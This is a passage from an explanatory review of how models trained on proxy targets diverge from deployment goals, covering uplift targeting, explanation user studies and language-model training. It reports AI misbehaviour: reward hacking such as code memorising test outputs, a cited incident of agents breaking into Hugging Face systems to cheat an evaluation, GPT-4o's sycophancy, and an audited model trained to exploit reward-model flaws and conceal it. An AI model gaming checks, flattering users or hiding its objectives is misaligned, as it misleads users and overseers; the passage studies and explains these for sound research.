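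Y(1) is a person's outcome with the remedy, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and the formula averages the difference between them over people with features x. A risk model estimates only Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, but in a randomised trial an analyst can compare similar people who did and did not receive the remedy.

*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) examines this problem in customer churn, which is when customers leave a company. Companies commonly predict who will leave and send those customers an offer. Ascarza analysed two field experiments. In one, a North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal letters. In the other, a Middle Eastern mobile phone company texted customers an offer of extra credit. Both chose at random who received the offer, so she could estimate which kinds of customer responded.

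According to the prize committee's statement in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for Retention Futility*, choosing customers by their sensitivity to the offer, instead of their risk of leaving, reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. The committee also reports that, in some cases, sending the offer to the customers most likely to leave increased churn. One possible reason is that an offer reminds dissatisfied customers that they are free to go.

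*Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* builds profit into the loss function. Its method ranks customers by how much profit an offer would add after its cost, and penalises errors by how much money they lose. In two field experiments, this produced significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models did, and the gain came from reformulating the problem rather than explaining the old formulation.

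In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024) analysed two trials with over 53,000 community college students in New York, who had to renew their applications for federal financial aid each year. Students chosen at random received texts and emails encouraging them to apply before a June deadline. The reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

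Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the colleges could have reminded only half of the students. They estimated the results of each rule for choosing that half, using data from students they had left out when building the rule.

| Students who get reminders | Share of all students filing on time | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0% |
| The half least likely to file | about 38.5% | under a third |
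| A random half | about 40% | 50% |
| The half with the highest estimated effect | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half chosen by the best rule | about 41.7% | about 75% |

Reminding the students who seemed to need it most worked less well than reminding students chosen at random. Students who were unlikely to file were also hard to persuade, and some had already dropped out. The reminders worked best on students who were close to filing anyway.

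The same predictions worked well when Athey and colleagues reversed the list and started with the students most likely to file. With large numbers of reminders, this rule even did better than ranking students directly by estimated effect. The same model therefore supported both a good rule and a harmful one, and either might have seemed sensible before the experiment.

The best rule also used these predictions. It assumed that a reminder adds a fixed amount, β, to each student's log-odds of filing:

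log-odds of filing = α(x) + β × reminder

Here α(x) comes from the predicted chance of filing without a reminder. A fixed change in log-odds changes the chance of filing most for people whose chance is near 50%. If a reminder raises a 50% chance to 57%, the same β raises a 5% chance only to 6.5% and a 95% chance to 96.2%. The rule therefore favoured students with intermediate chances. It probably beat the direct estimates because the chance of filing is easy to predict, while effects are hard to measure for small groups of students. But the advantage is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for the two rules' shares of the gain overlap (67% to 84% and 60% to 77%).

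The colleges should probably remind everyone, since messages are cheap and Athey and colleagues found no sign that the reminders discouraged anyone. The comparison matters more for expensive remedies, such as personal tutoring, although tutoring might help quite different students most. If a college cares more about helping students who are unlikely to apply, it needs to offer them a different kind of help, because reminders did little for them in the trial.

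Ranking by risk can still be the better choice when estimates of the effect are noisy, as Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022) found in work cited by Athey and colleagues. The same choice arises in medicine, where Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) compared treating the patients at highest risk from high blood pressure with treating those who would benefit most.

### When prediction is enough

Some decisions can be made without knowing causes. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast two people thinking about rain. One faces a drought and is considering paying for a rain dance, so she needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and needs only a good forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella.

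Kleinberg and colleagues express the difference in a formula. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of the decision on the payoff is:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct value of the decision for a given outcome, such as how useful an umbrella is if it rains. Computing it requires predicting Y. The term in brackets is the value of changing the outcome, and it includes ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the decision on the outcome. An umbrella has no effect on rain, so the bracketed term is zero and only the prediction matters. A rain dance has no direct value, so its value depends entirely on the bracketed term.

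An airline deciding how many spare engines to keep ready has an umbrella problem, because it only needs to predict failures, and the alarm-based model is an excellent tool for that. The model can rely on either causes or symptoms, as long as the alarm remains as reliable as it was in the records. Redesigning the seal, however, is useful only if fewer engines fail as a result.

Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. The operation relieves pain, but recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within a year gets little benefit. They predicted which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery, using the insurance records of 98,090 older Americans who had one of these operations in 2010. They excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them, which would mean the decision to operate had affected the outcome.

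About 4% of all the patients died in that period, but among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24% died. In a simulation, the researchers gave these high-risk patients' operations to other eligible people with average risk. Nationally, this would have avoided 10,512 futile operations a year and redirected $158 million to people who would live to benefit. It would also have postponed surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived the year, and someone has to weigh those delays against the gain.

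The example also depends on the highest-risk patients not having more to gain from surgery than others. If they were in the most pain, operating on them might still be worthwhile. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this indirectly and found that physical therapy, joint injections and doctor visits for joint pain did not vary significantly with predicted risk.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimated the value of algorithmic predictions in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They report large benefits at no net cost to the government in every case they studied, and recommend more development and careful evaluation before anyone expands these programmes.

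Many decisions fall between the umbrella and rain dance examples. A maintenance crew that inspects engines when the alarm sounds is trying to prevent failures. In the invented fleet, it would inspect 169 engines, including 126 of the 140 that are going to fail. If the crew can repair nearly any damage it finds then, the engines at greatest risk also gain most from inspection, and ranking them by risk works well. If some damage is beyond repair by the time the engine vibrates, the crew has the same problem as the colleges and would do better to inspect the engines it can still save.

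## Do people notice the problem when they are given explanations?

In the pneumonia case, an explanation led doctors to notice a mismatch, but one case can't show how often this happens. Researchers have therefore run experiments comparing people who see explanations with people who don't, though most of these test whether people notice other kinds of faults. In some, the model relies on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task, and in others it makes a large mistake on a single case. Noticing these faults takes some of the same skills as noticing a mismatched objective, but people might do better or worse when the model works as intended and only the goal has changed.

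### Models with a planted fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted spurious signals in image models, so they knew what a good explanation should reveal. In one task, a model judged a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and the model learned to treat the tag as a sign of that stage. Other versions used stripes or a blurred background as the signal. The researchers did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

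To confirm that a model had learned the signal, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85% of these images then switched to the class linked to the signal, and normal if fewer than 10% did. They then tried heatmaps (feature attribution for images), concept tests and training-example ranking, and measured three things:

- **Known signal:** whether the explanation points to the signal when the image contains it.
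- **Cause for concern:** whether a spurious model's explanations look like a normal model's on images without the signal. If they do, someone who doesn't know about the signal has little reason to worry.
- **False alarm:** whether a normal model's explanations look like a spurious model's on images that contain the signal.

The study compared heatmaps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for random ones. On hand X-rays with the tag, the spurious models' heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. Someone who looked at the heatmap for a tagged X-ray would probably see the problem. Blur was much harder to find, with no score above 0.35 on any of the three data sets.

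On X-rays without the tag, most of the methods produced somewhat different heatmaps for spurious and normal models. But an operator usually has only one model and can't make that comparison, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not reveal an unknown tag. Concept tests detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but their results for medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not distinguish spurious models from normal ones. Training-example ranking helped only if the user happened to choose an image with the signal.

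The heatmaps also produced false alarms. When the researchers showed normal models an image with the tag, the heatmaps often highlighted it, although adding the tag hardly ever changed these models' predictions. Their similarity to the ideal "tag only" heatmap ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. Guided backpropagation was the best heatmap method at marking a known tag, but it was also the most prone to false alarms. Concept tests produced fewer. An engineer who sees a tag highlighted in a heatmap therefore can't conclude that the model relies on it. Adding or removing the tag and checking whether the prediction changes is a better test, but she has to suspect the tag first.

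The researchers also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
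|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants rejected the spurious model only when the signal was visible and they had both a warning and concept tests. Those who had a warning but no explanations rated the spurious model above the normal one.

The explanations were of some use to unwarned participants. Their median rating of the spurious model fell from 4 to 3 with every method, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so they had become less enthusiastic about the model without rejecting it. When the explanations were training examples, these participants gave the normal model the same median rating.

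### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared between methods. In their toy test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, compared with 1.000 for a perfect heatmap.

The researchers' alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each spurious signal, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They used explanations from 70 of each to train the classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The classifier's accuracy on this test is the divergence score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

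All three types of explanation scored above 0.5 on both of the simple image sets that Cardozo and colleagues tried. On pictures of three-dimensional shapes, the classifier identified spurious models from their heatmaps at least 98% of the time. It did almost as well on pictures that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class linked to it. The researchers could see nothing in those heatmaps that would help a person recognize the model as spurious.

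The two studies answer different questions, so their results can both be true. Cardozo and colleagues tested whether explanations contain information about a fault, without human participants. Their classifier had also learned from 140 models whose faults were already known, an advantage that an operator lacks. A company with one model and no idea what might be wrong with it can't train such a classifier. Still, the result suggests that software could eventually find some faults in explanations that look fine to people.

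Heatmaps can also teach people something useful on some tasks but not on others. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) showed people a model's decisions with heatmaps, then had them predict what it would decide on new images. Heatmaps helped when the model told wolves from huskies by the background, and when it classified leaves by features that most people don't know. They did not help with a harder set of ordinary photographs. Evidence that a method works on one task is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work on another.

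### Catching a bad prediction

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a model that people can read avoids the problems of heatmaps. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features. Some saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in people's estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

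People who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, even though participants would, on average, have done better by copying the model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. Participants who could see the model's weights had the information to work this out, yet in the first experiment they corrected the inflated price less than those who couldn't see the weights. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

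Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made a detectable difference. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The weights again made people worse at correcting the error, but only among participants who didn't see the message. The message led people to correct more whether or not they saw the weights, but writing it required knowing which apartments were unusual.

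These participants were members of the public working on an unfamiliar task for a few dollars. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised study with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

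A reasonably accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when heatmaps accompanied its predictions. Deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heatmaps could therefore have prevented a good part of the harm, but in the middle of that range the clinicians would still have been much more accurate without the model.

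The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as areas of low bone density. Heatmaps show where a model detected something but not what it detected, so to recognise the fault, a clinician had to see that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density is a sign of age, and infer that the model was using age as a shortcut. Clinicians would not have needed to make these inferences if the explanation had been a sentence such as "patients over 80 get a higher score".

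### What clinicians say and what they do

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. About two-thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. The table covers the studies that measured each outcome directly.

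| Outcome | Studies | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians found the explanations understandable | 33 | 25 |
| Clinicians trusted the model more | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnoses improved | 34 | 23 |
| Clinicians found the explanations useful | 22 | 20 |
| Clinicians were less likely to accept wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

The last row matters most for detecting a fault, and it has the fewest studies and the worst results. In one study, researchers deliberately chose wrong predictions to show ten clinicians, who went along with the model in 86% of those cases. In another, more detailed explanations reduced the diagnostic accuracy of 28 clinicians reading breast cancer scans. The two studies with positive results changed how clinicians worked with the AI. One presented evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the other offered similar past cases to compare.

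The count of improved diagnoses is probably too high. Ud Din and colleagues include a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%. The prediction accounted for 5.2 of the 6 points gained, and the 0.8 points added with the heatmap were not statistically significant. Of the decisions surgeons changed after seeing the heatmap, 31% changed for the worse.

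Results in working hospitals also vary. When 45 emergency doctors received AI predictions with heatmaps during routine work, they didn't change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. Another study, at three centres, reported a significant improvement.

Asking clinicians whether they understand an explanation is a poor substitute for testing them. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often overestimated how well they understood the AI's output. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians examined a mannequin in six simulated sepsis cases and prescribed treatment with AI advice that was sometimes unsafe. According to the review, eye tracking showed that physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

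A study of insulin doses went further and gave clinicians explanations that were wrong. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, had eight clinicians choose doses for 40 cases. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's recommendation and 0.89 with explanations added. The change from adding explanations was not statistically significant, but the clinicians' confidence rose at each step, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10.

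For ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the explanations so that features appeared with the wrong effects. The benefit of the AI shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians. If the clinicians had recognised the explanations as nonsense and ignored them, they should have done about as well as with the recommendation alone. The size of the effect is uncertain because the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence and the sample was only eight people.

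The same study illustrates a less obvious danger. He and colleagues added medical rules to the method that generates explanations, so that doctors would find the explanations sensible. For example, one patient's glucose had risen after a cut in insulin. In the original explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose, which contradicts medical knowledge, but in the revised explanation it raised the dose. Across 40 cases, the overlap between the explanations' ten main items and the features that experts considered most important rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

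But the rules changed only the explanations, not the dosing model. The revision may have corrected the original explanation if the explanation method had made a mistake, but it hid a fault if the model really did lower the dose for that reason. The asthma rule also contradicted medical knowledge, and a method designed to remove such contradictions might have removed the doctors' only clue that the model was flawed.

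### Measuring an explanation by the decision it improves

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves a specific decision. The evaluator first lists the possible actions a and the possible states of the world s, and assigns a utility u(a, s) to each combination. The best average result that anyone can achieve with information V is:

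R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | V ] ]

The inner part is the expected utility of an action, given what the person knows. The person picks the best action each time, and the outer E averages over cases.

One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it is worth a fixed amount in between, say 0.5. Suppose half the patients have X-rays that indicate a 70% risk and the other half a 10% risk (these numbers are invented). Without the X-rays, the best policy is to biopsy nobody, which is worth 0.5. With them, the doctor can biopsy only the high-risk half, which is worth (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6. An explanation that helps doctors use the X-rays can therefore add at most 0.1.

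Measuring how much an explanation actually helps requires an experiment. If doctors average 0.54 with the X-rays and the model's prediction, and 0.56 when they also see an explanation, the explanation adds 0.02. Guo and colleagues call this its behavioural value. Knowing the maximum possible gain helps to interpret a disappointing result, because an explanation can't improve decisions much if there is little room for improvement.

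They also prove that an ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from an explanation. The explanation is computed from the features and the prediction, so it adds no information about the patient to what they already contain. An explanation can help real people only because they miss some of the information in the features.

Despite this proof, explanations can still help people find a mismatch. Unlike the ideal decision-maker, an operator with a new goal usually doesn't already know how the features relate to the outcome that matters. Her decision is also different, because she has to choose whether to use the model at all, as the participants who rated the dog-breed models did. She can learn things about the model from an explanation that she can't learn from a single patient's features and prediction.

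This approach mainly helps an operator with a new goal by requiring someone to write the goal down. If a hospital wants to find patients who need care, the state s should be their need, not the cost of their care. Many user studies score people by whether they match a recorded answer. If that answer were cost, an explanation that persuaded doctors to follow the cost model would look like a success. Even with s defined as need, the hospital would still have to measure need for at least some patients.

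None of the experiments described here directly tested a changed goal. Such a test would give people a model that predicts its label well and has no planted fault, then ask them whether it suits a second purpose. An engineer might do better on this test than the unwarned participants did, because she knows her own goal and can compare it with a list of features. She might also do worse, because the features may not look odd. A heatmap that highlights a hospital tag looks wrong to anyone who understands the task, but the features of the health-cost algorithm looked sensible.

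### Why the pneumonia doctors succeeded

The doctors who questioned the asthma rule were experts, but biased models misled other expert clinicians. Medical knowledge seems necessary to notice this kind of fault, but not sufficient.

The doctors also had a rule in words that named a feature and the direction of its effect, so they could compare it directly with what they knew. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, only one method led people to reject a spurious model, and it was also the only one that named what it was testing.

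Another difference is that the pneumonia team was reviewing a model and had no patient waiting. Most participants in the other studies had to make a diagnosis or estimate a price while also reading the explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' results suggest that this matters, since people did better when they formed their own view first or when a message directed their attention to the problem. But time and the right task are not enough either, since most of Adebayo and colleagues' participants didn't reject the model even though they were judging the model itself.

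Finally, the team could read rules that applied to every patient. A clinician who sees one heatmap at a time would have to notice the same oddity in many patients before suspecting a general fault. In the apartment study, for example, the researchers knew from reading the model's weights that it would misprice an apartment with too many bathrooms. But seeing the same weights while pricing apartments one by one made participants less likely to notice the problem.

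No experiment has varied all four conditions, so nobody knows how much each contributes. The comparison also favours the pneumonia case, because people retell cases in which doctors caught the fault. If another team read a similar list of rules and missed a dangerous one, there may be no record of it.

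## How does the problem appear in language models?

A chat model such as ChatGPT goes through several rounds of training, each with its own target. The deployment goal is roughly true and useful help, but no round targets it directly, because developers have no record of whether each answer was true and helped the person who asked. They use proxies instead, and each proxy leaves out a different part of the goal.

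### What each round of training rewards

At first, the model learns to predict text. For each passage in its training data, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is low if the token that actually comes next had a high probability:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

This target favours whatever people tend to write, true or not. Suppose 100 passages begin a sentence about the cause of colds with the same words, and 70 finish it with a popular myth and 30 with the correct answer. A model that assigns 70% probability to the myth and 30% to the correct answer has an average loss of 0.61. A model that assigns 10% to the myth and 90% to the correct answer has an average loss of 1.64, so training favours the first model.

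A model trained only on this target continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these as ideal responses written by people or existing models. The loss stays the same, but the model now imitates selected answers, including any mistakes in them.

Comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one, so developers also collect preference data. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

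P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that 73% of people would choose A. Next, the chat model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, give the usual form of the target for a response y to a prompt x:

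reward = r(x, y) − β × [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the probability that the current chat model gives the response, π_ref is the probability that a reference model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference model is usually the chat model as it was before this round. The penalty discourages the model from changing too much in order to raise its score, but it doesn't make the score a better measure of helpfulness. Someone comparing two answers to a medical question may be unable to check either and may choose the longer or more confident one. Chen and colleagues list verbosity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) among the shortcuts that models learn this way.

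For mathematics and programming, developers can use automatic checks instead of human preferences. A program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against a set of tests. But if the task is to write code that sorts any list, and the tests use only three lists, code that stores the three correct results will pass. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

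*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, calls reward hacking a growing problem in AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. It cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Goodfire found a signal in models' internal activity that accompanies reward hacking, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect it.

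### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, which cover whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written principles, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

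An invented example shows how this can happen when the total reward is a weighted average of two signals.

| | Candid response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Thumbs signal | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if thumbs count for 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Total if thumbs count for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

With the larger weight, training makes flattery more likely, although the main signal still favours candour.

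Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on data sets in areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. A small group of users who tried it also seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks did not test for it. It released the update because of the positive user trial, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

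The user trial measured thumbs ratings, preferences between responses and how much people used the model. It had much the same weakness as the new reward signal, because a model trained to get more thumbs-up ratings should do well in a trial that counts them.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see the model was not behaving as intended, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI said in its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can click thumbs-up immediately but won't know for months whether the advice was good.

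OpenAI says that people had also begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery probably does more harm in personal advice than in help with a spreadsheet, so the same fault mattered more as the deployment goal changed.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment. Neither of its accounts compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so they don't show how much that signal contributed. The case is also limited evidence for trusting expert testers, because OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release checks and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

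### Explaining the preference data

People noticed GPT-4o's flattery without looking inside the model. But developers would prefer to find such problems before training, and one way is to examine what the feedback rewards. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that turns a set of human choices into written principles, which people can inspect for bias. Another AI model then applies the principles to check how well they account for the choices.

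Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use a different method that also doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what people prefer. It has three steps:

1. **Find the differences.** Software converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracts one response's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then re-expresses each difference using a few features from a set of 32. On average, four features are active for each pair.
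2. **Name them.** A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. A second model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep only features whose descriptions match reliably.
3. **Relate them to the choices.** A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

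The regression in the last step is:

P(A wins) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

σ converts any number into a probability, and β measures how strongly people's choices go with the feature. Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven widely used data sets. They found, among other things, the following changes in the chance of winning.

| Data set | What the response does | Change (percentage points) |
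|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

LMArena is a website where visitors compare chatbots. When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind its first result, they found that many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and that people had voted for the unsafe alternative. In HH-RLHF, a data set from the AI company Anthropic, people preferred responses that did not comply with such requests. Developers often mix data sets, so they may be training a model on contradictory targets without knowing it. The result for uncertainty in HH-RLHF suggests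 another risk, that a model could learn to sound certain even when it shouldn't, though people may simply have wanted an answer where one was possible.

The researchers then tested whether they could use this explanation to repair the data. They took the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the winning and losing responses, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, without hurting its accuracy on other subjects. Guessing would give 25% on the safety questions. They did not train a chat model with the new reward model. The mismatch also affected LMArena's public ranking of chatbots, which is based on its votes. Relabelling the votes moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess.

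The features capture only part of what people prefer. They predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that isn't interpretable. For some pairs in the Community Alignment data, people wrote why they chose a response, and 60% of these reasons matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for inactive features. Movva and colleagues caution that the features may not cause people's choices. But a reward model can learn from a correlation even if it isn't causal.

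A short description can also mislead. In the examples, sustainability seemed irrelevant to the questions people had asked. The description alone makes the result look like hostility to environmentalism, but 75% of the people who made the choices described themselves as being on the political left or in the centre. A developer would still want to prevent a model from learning to avoid sustainability where it is relevant.

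The method's largest gap is that it probably cannot reveal a preference for false answers, though it could reveal one for confident answers. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, partly because the numbers that represent a response's meaning are unlikely to show whether it is correct. The method also cannot detect a preference about something that never differs between the two responses.

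### Explaining the training run

A data set shows what people chose, but the chat model may respond to those choices in ways that nobody expects. Chen and colleagues therefore look at how a model's responses change during training. Their method, Obj-Disco, uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals, and the reward for each response. It tries to approximate the reward with a short list of objectives in plain language, such as "increase response length":

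reward ≈ C(objective 1, objective 2, …, objective k)

Each objective gives a response a score from 0 to 1, and C is a simple function, such as a weighted sum. The method builds the list one objective at a time:

1. It collects responses to a random pool of prompts from every checkpoint and selects the prompts on which the current list predicts the reward worst.
2. It shows a language model how the responses to these prompts changed over training, along with the objectives already on the list, and asks for the main trend.
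3. It scores the suggestions and picks the one that most reduces the remaining error.
4. It checks that several other language models, given only the description, would score responses in much the same way. It also checks that the average score follows a simple curve over the course of training.
5. It adds the objective to the list if it passes both checks, then starts again with the errors that remain.

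Suppose the list of objectives contains only "give more specific advice", and the reward predicted from it is 0.5 for a response that actually earned 0.9. If responses with errors this large keep getting longer from one checkpoint to the next, the language model will probably suggest length as the next objective.

To test a list, Chen and colleagues trained a new model on it and measured how much of the original reward the new model earned:

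model fit = average reward of the model trained on the list / average reward of the original model

The fit was above 90% in every setting, including some with popular public reward models. In a user study, people saw a response from the original model and chose the most similar of four others. They chose the Obj-Disco model's response 35.6% of the time and the next best, from a simpler method, 27.1% of the time. Random choice would give 25%, so the copy was recognisably closer to the original than the others were, but far from identical.

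A list of objectives with a 90% fit to the reward can also leave out the most important one. In a case study, the researchers used a public reward model designed to promote helpfulness. One of the resulting lists gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear advice, 0.27 to length and 0.08 to "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". A list without the last item might fit the reward nearly as well, but the developer would miss the one objective that conflicts with the goal.

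Chen and colleagues repeated the case study 34 times. Obj-Disco found an objective of this undesirable kind in 58.8% of the runs, so a developer who ran it only once would have missed the problem about two times in five. Asking a language model to infer all the objectives at once from a random sample never found one. Checking a list of 15 objectives that people had written beforehand found one in 44.1% of runs. This method did not do much worse than Obj-Disco and needs no open-ended search, but it works only if someone has already thought of the problem.

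The method also presents examples of how responses changed, to show what each objective means in practice. People who saw these examples identified the right objective from four options only 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% for people who saw random ones. The method is expensive to run, and a business that only buys access to a chat model lacks the checkpoints and rewards needed to use it.

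### Auditing a finished model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could discover what objective a trained model had learned. They first trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

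Four teams who knew nothing about this objective investigated the model, and three of them found it. Those three had the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective. The successful teams searched the training data, wrote prompts designed to make the model reveal its behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious concepts inside it.

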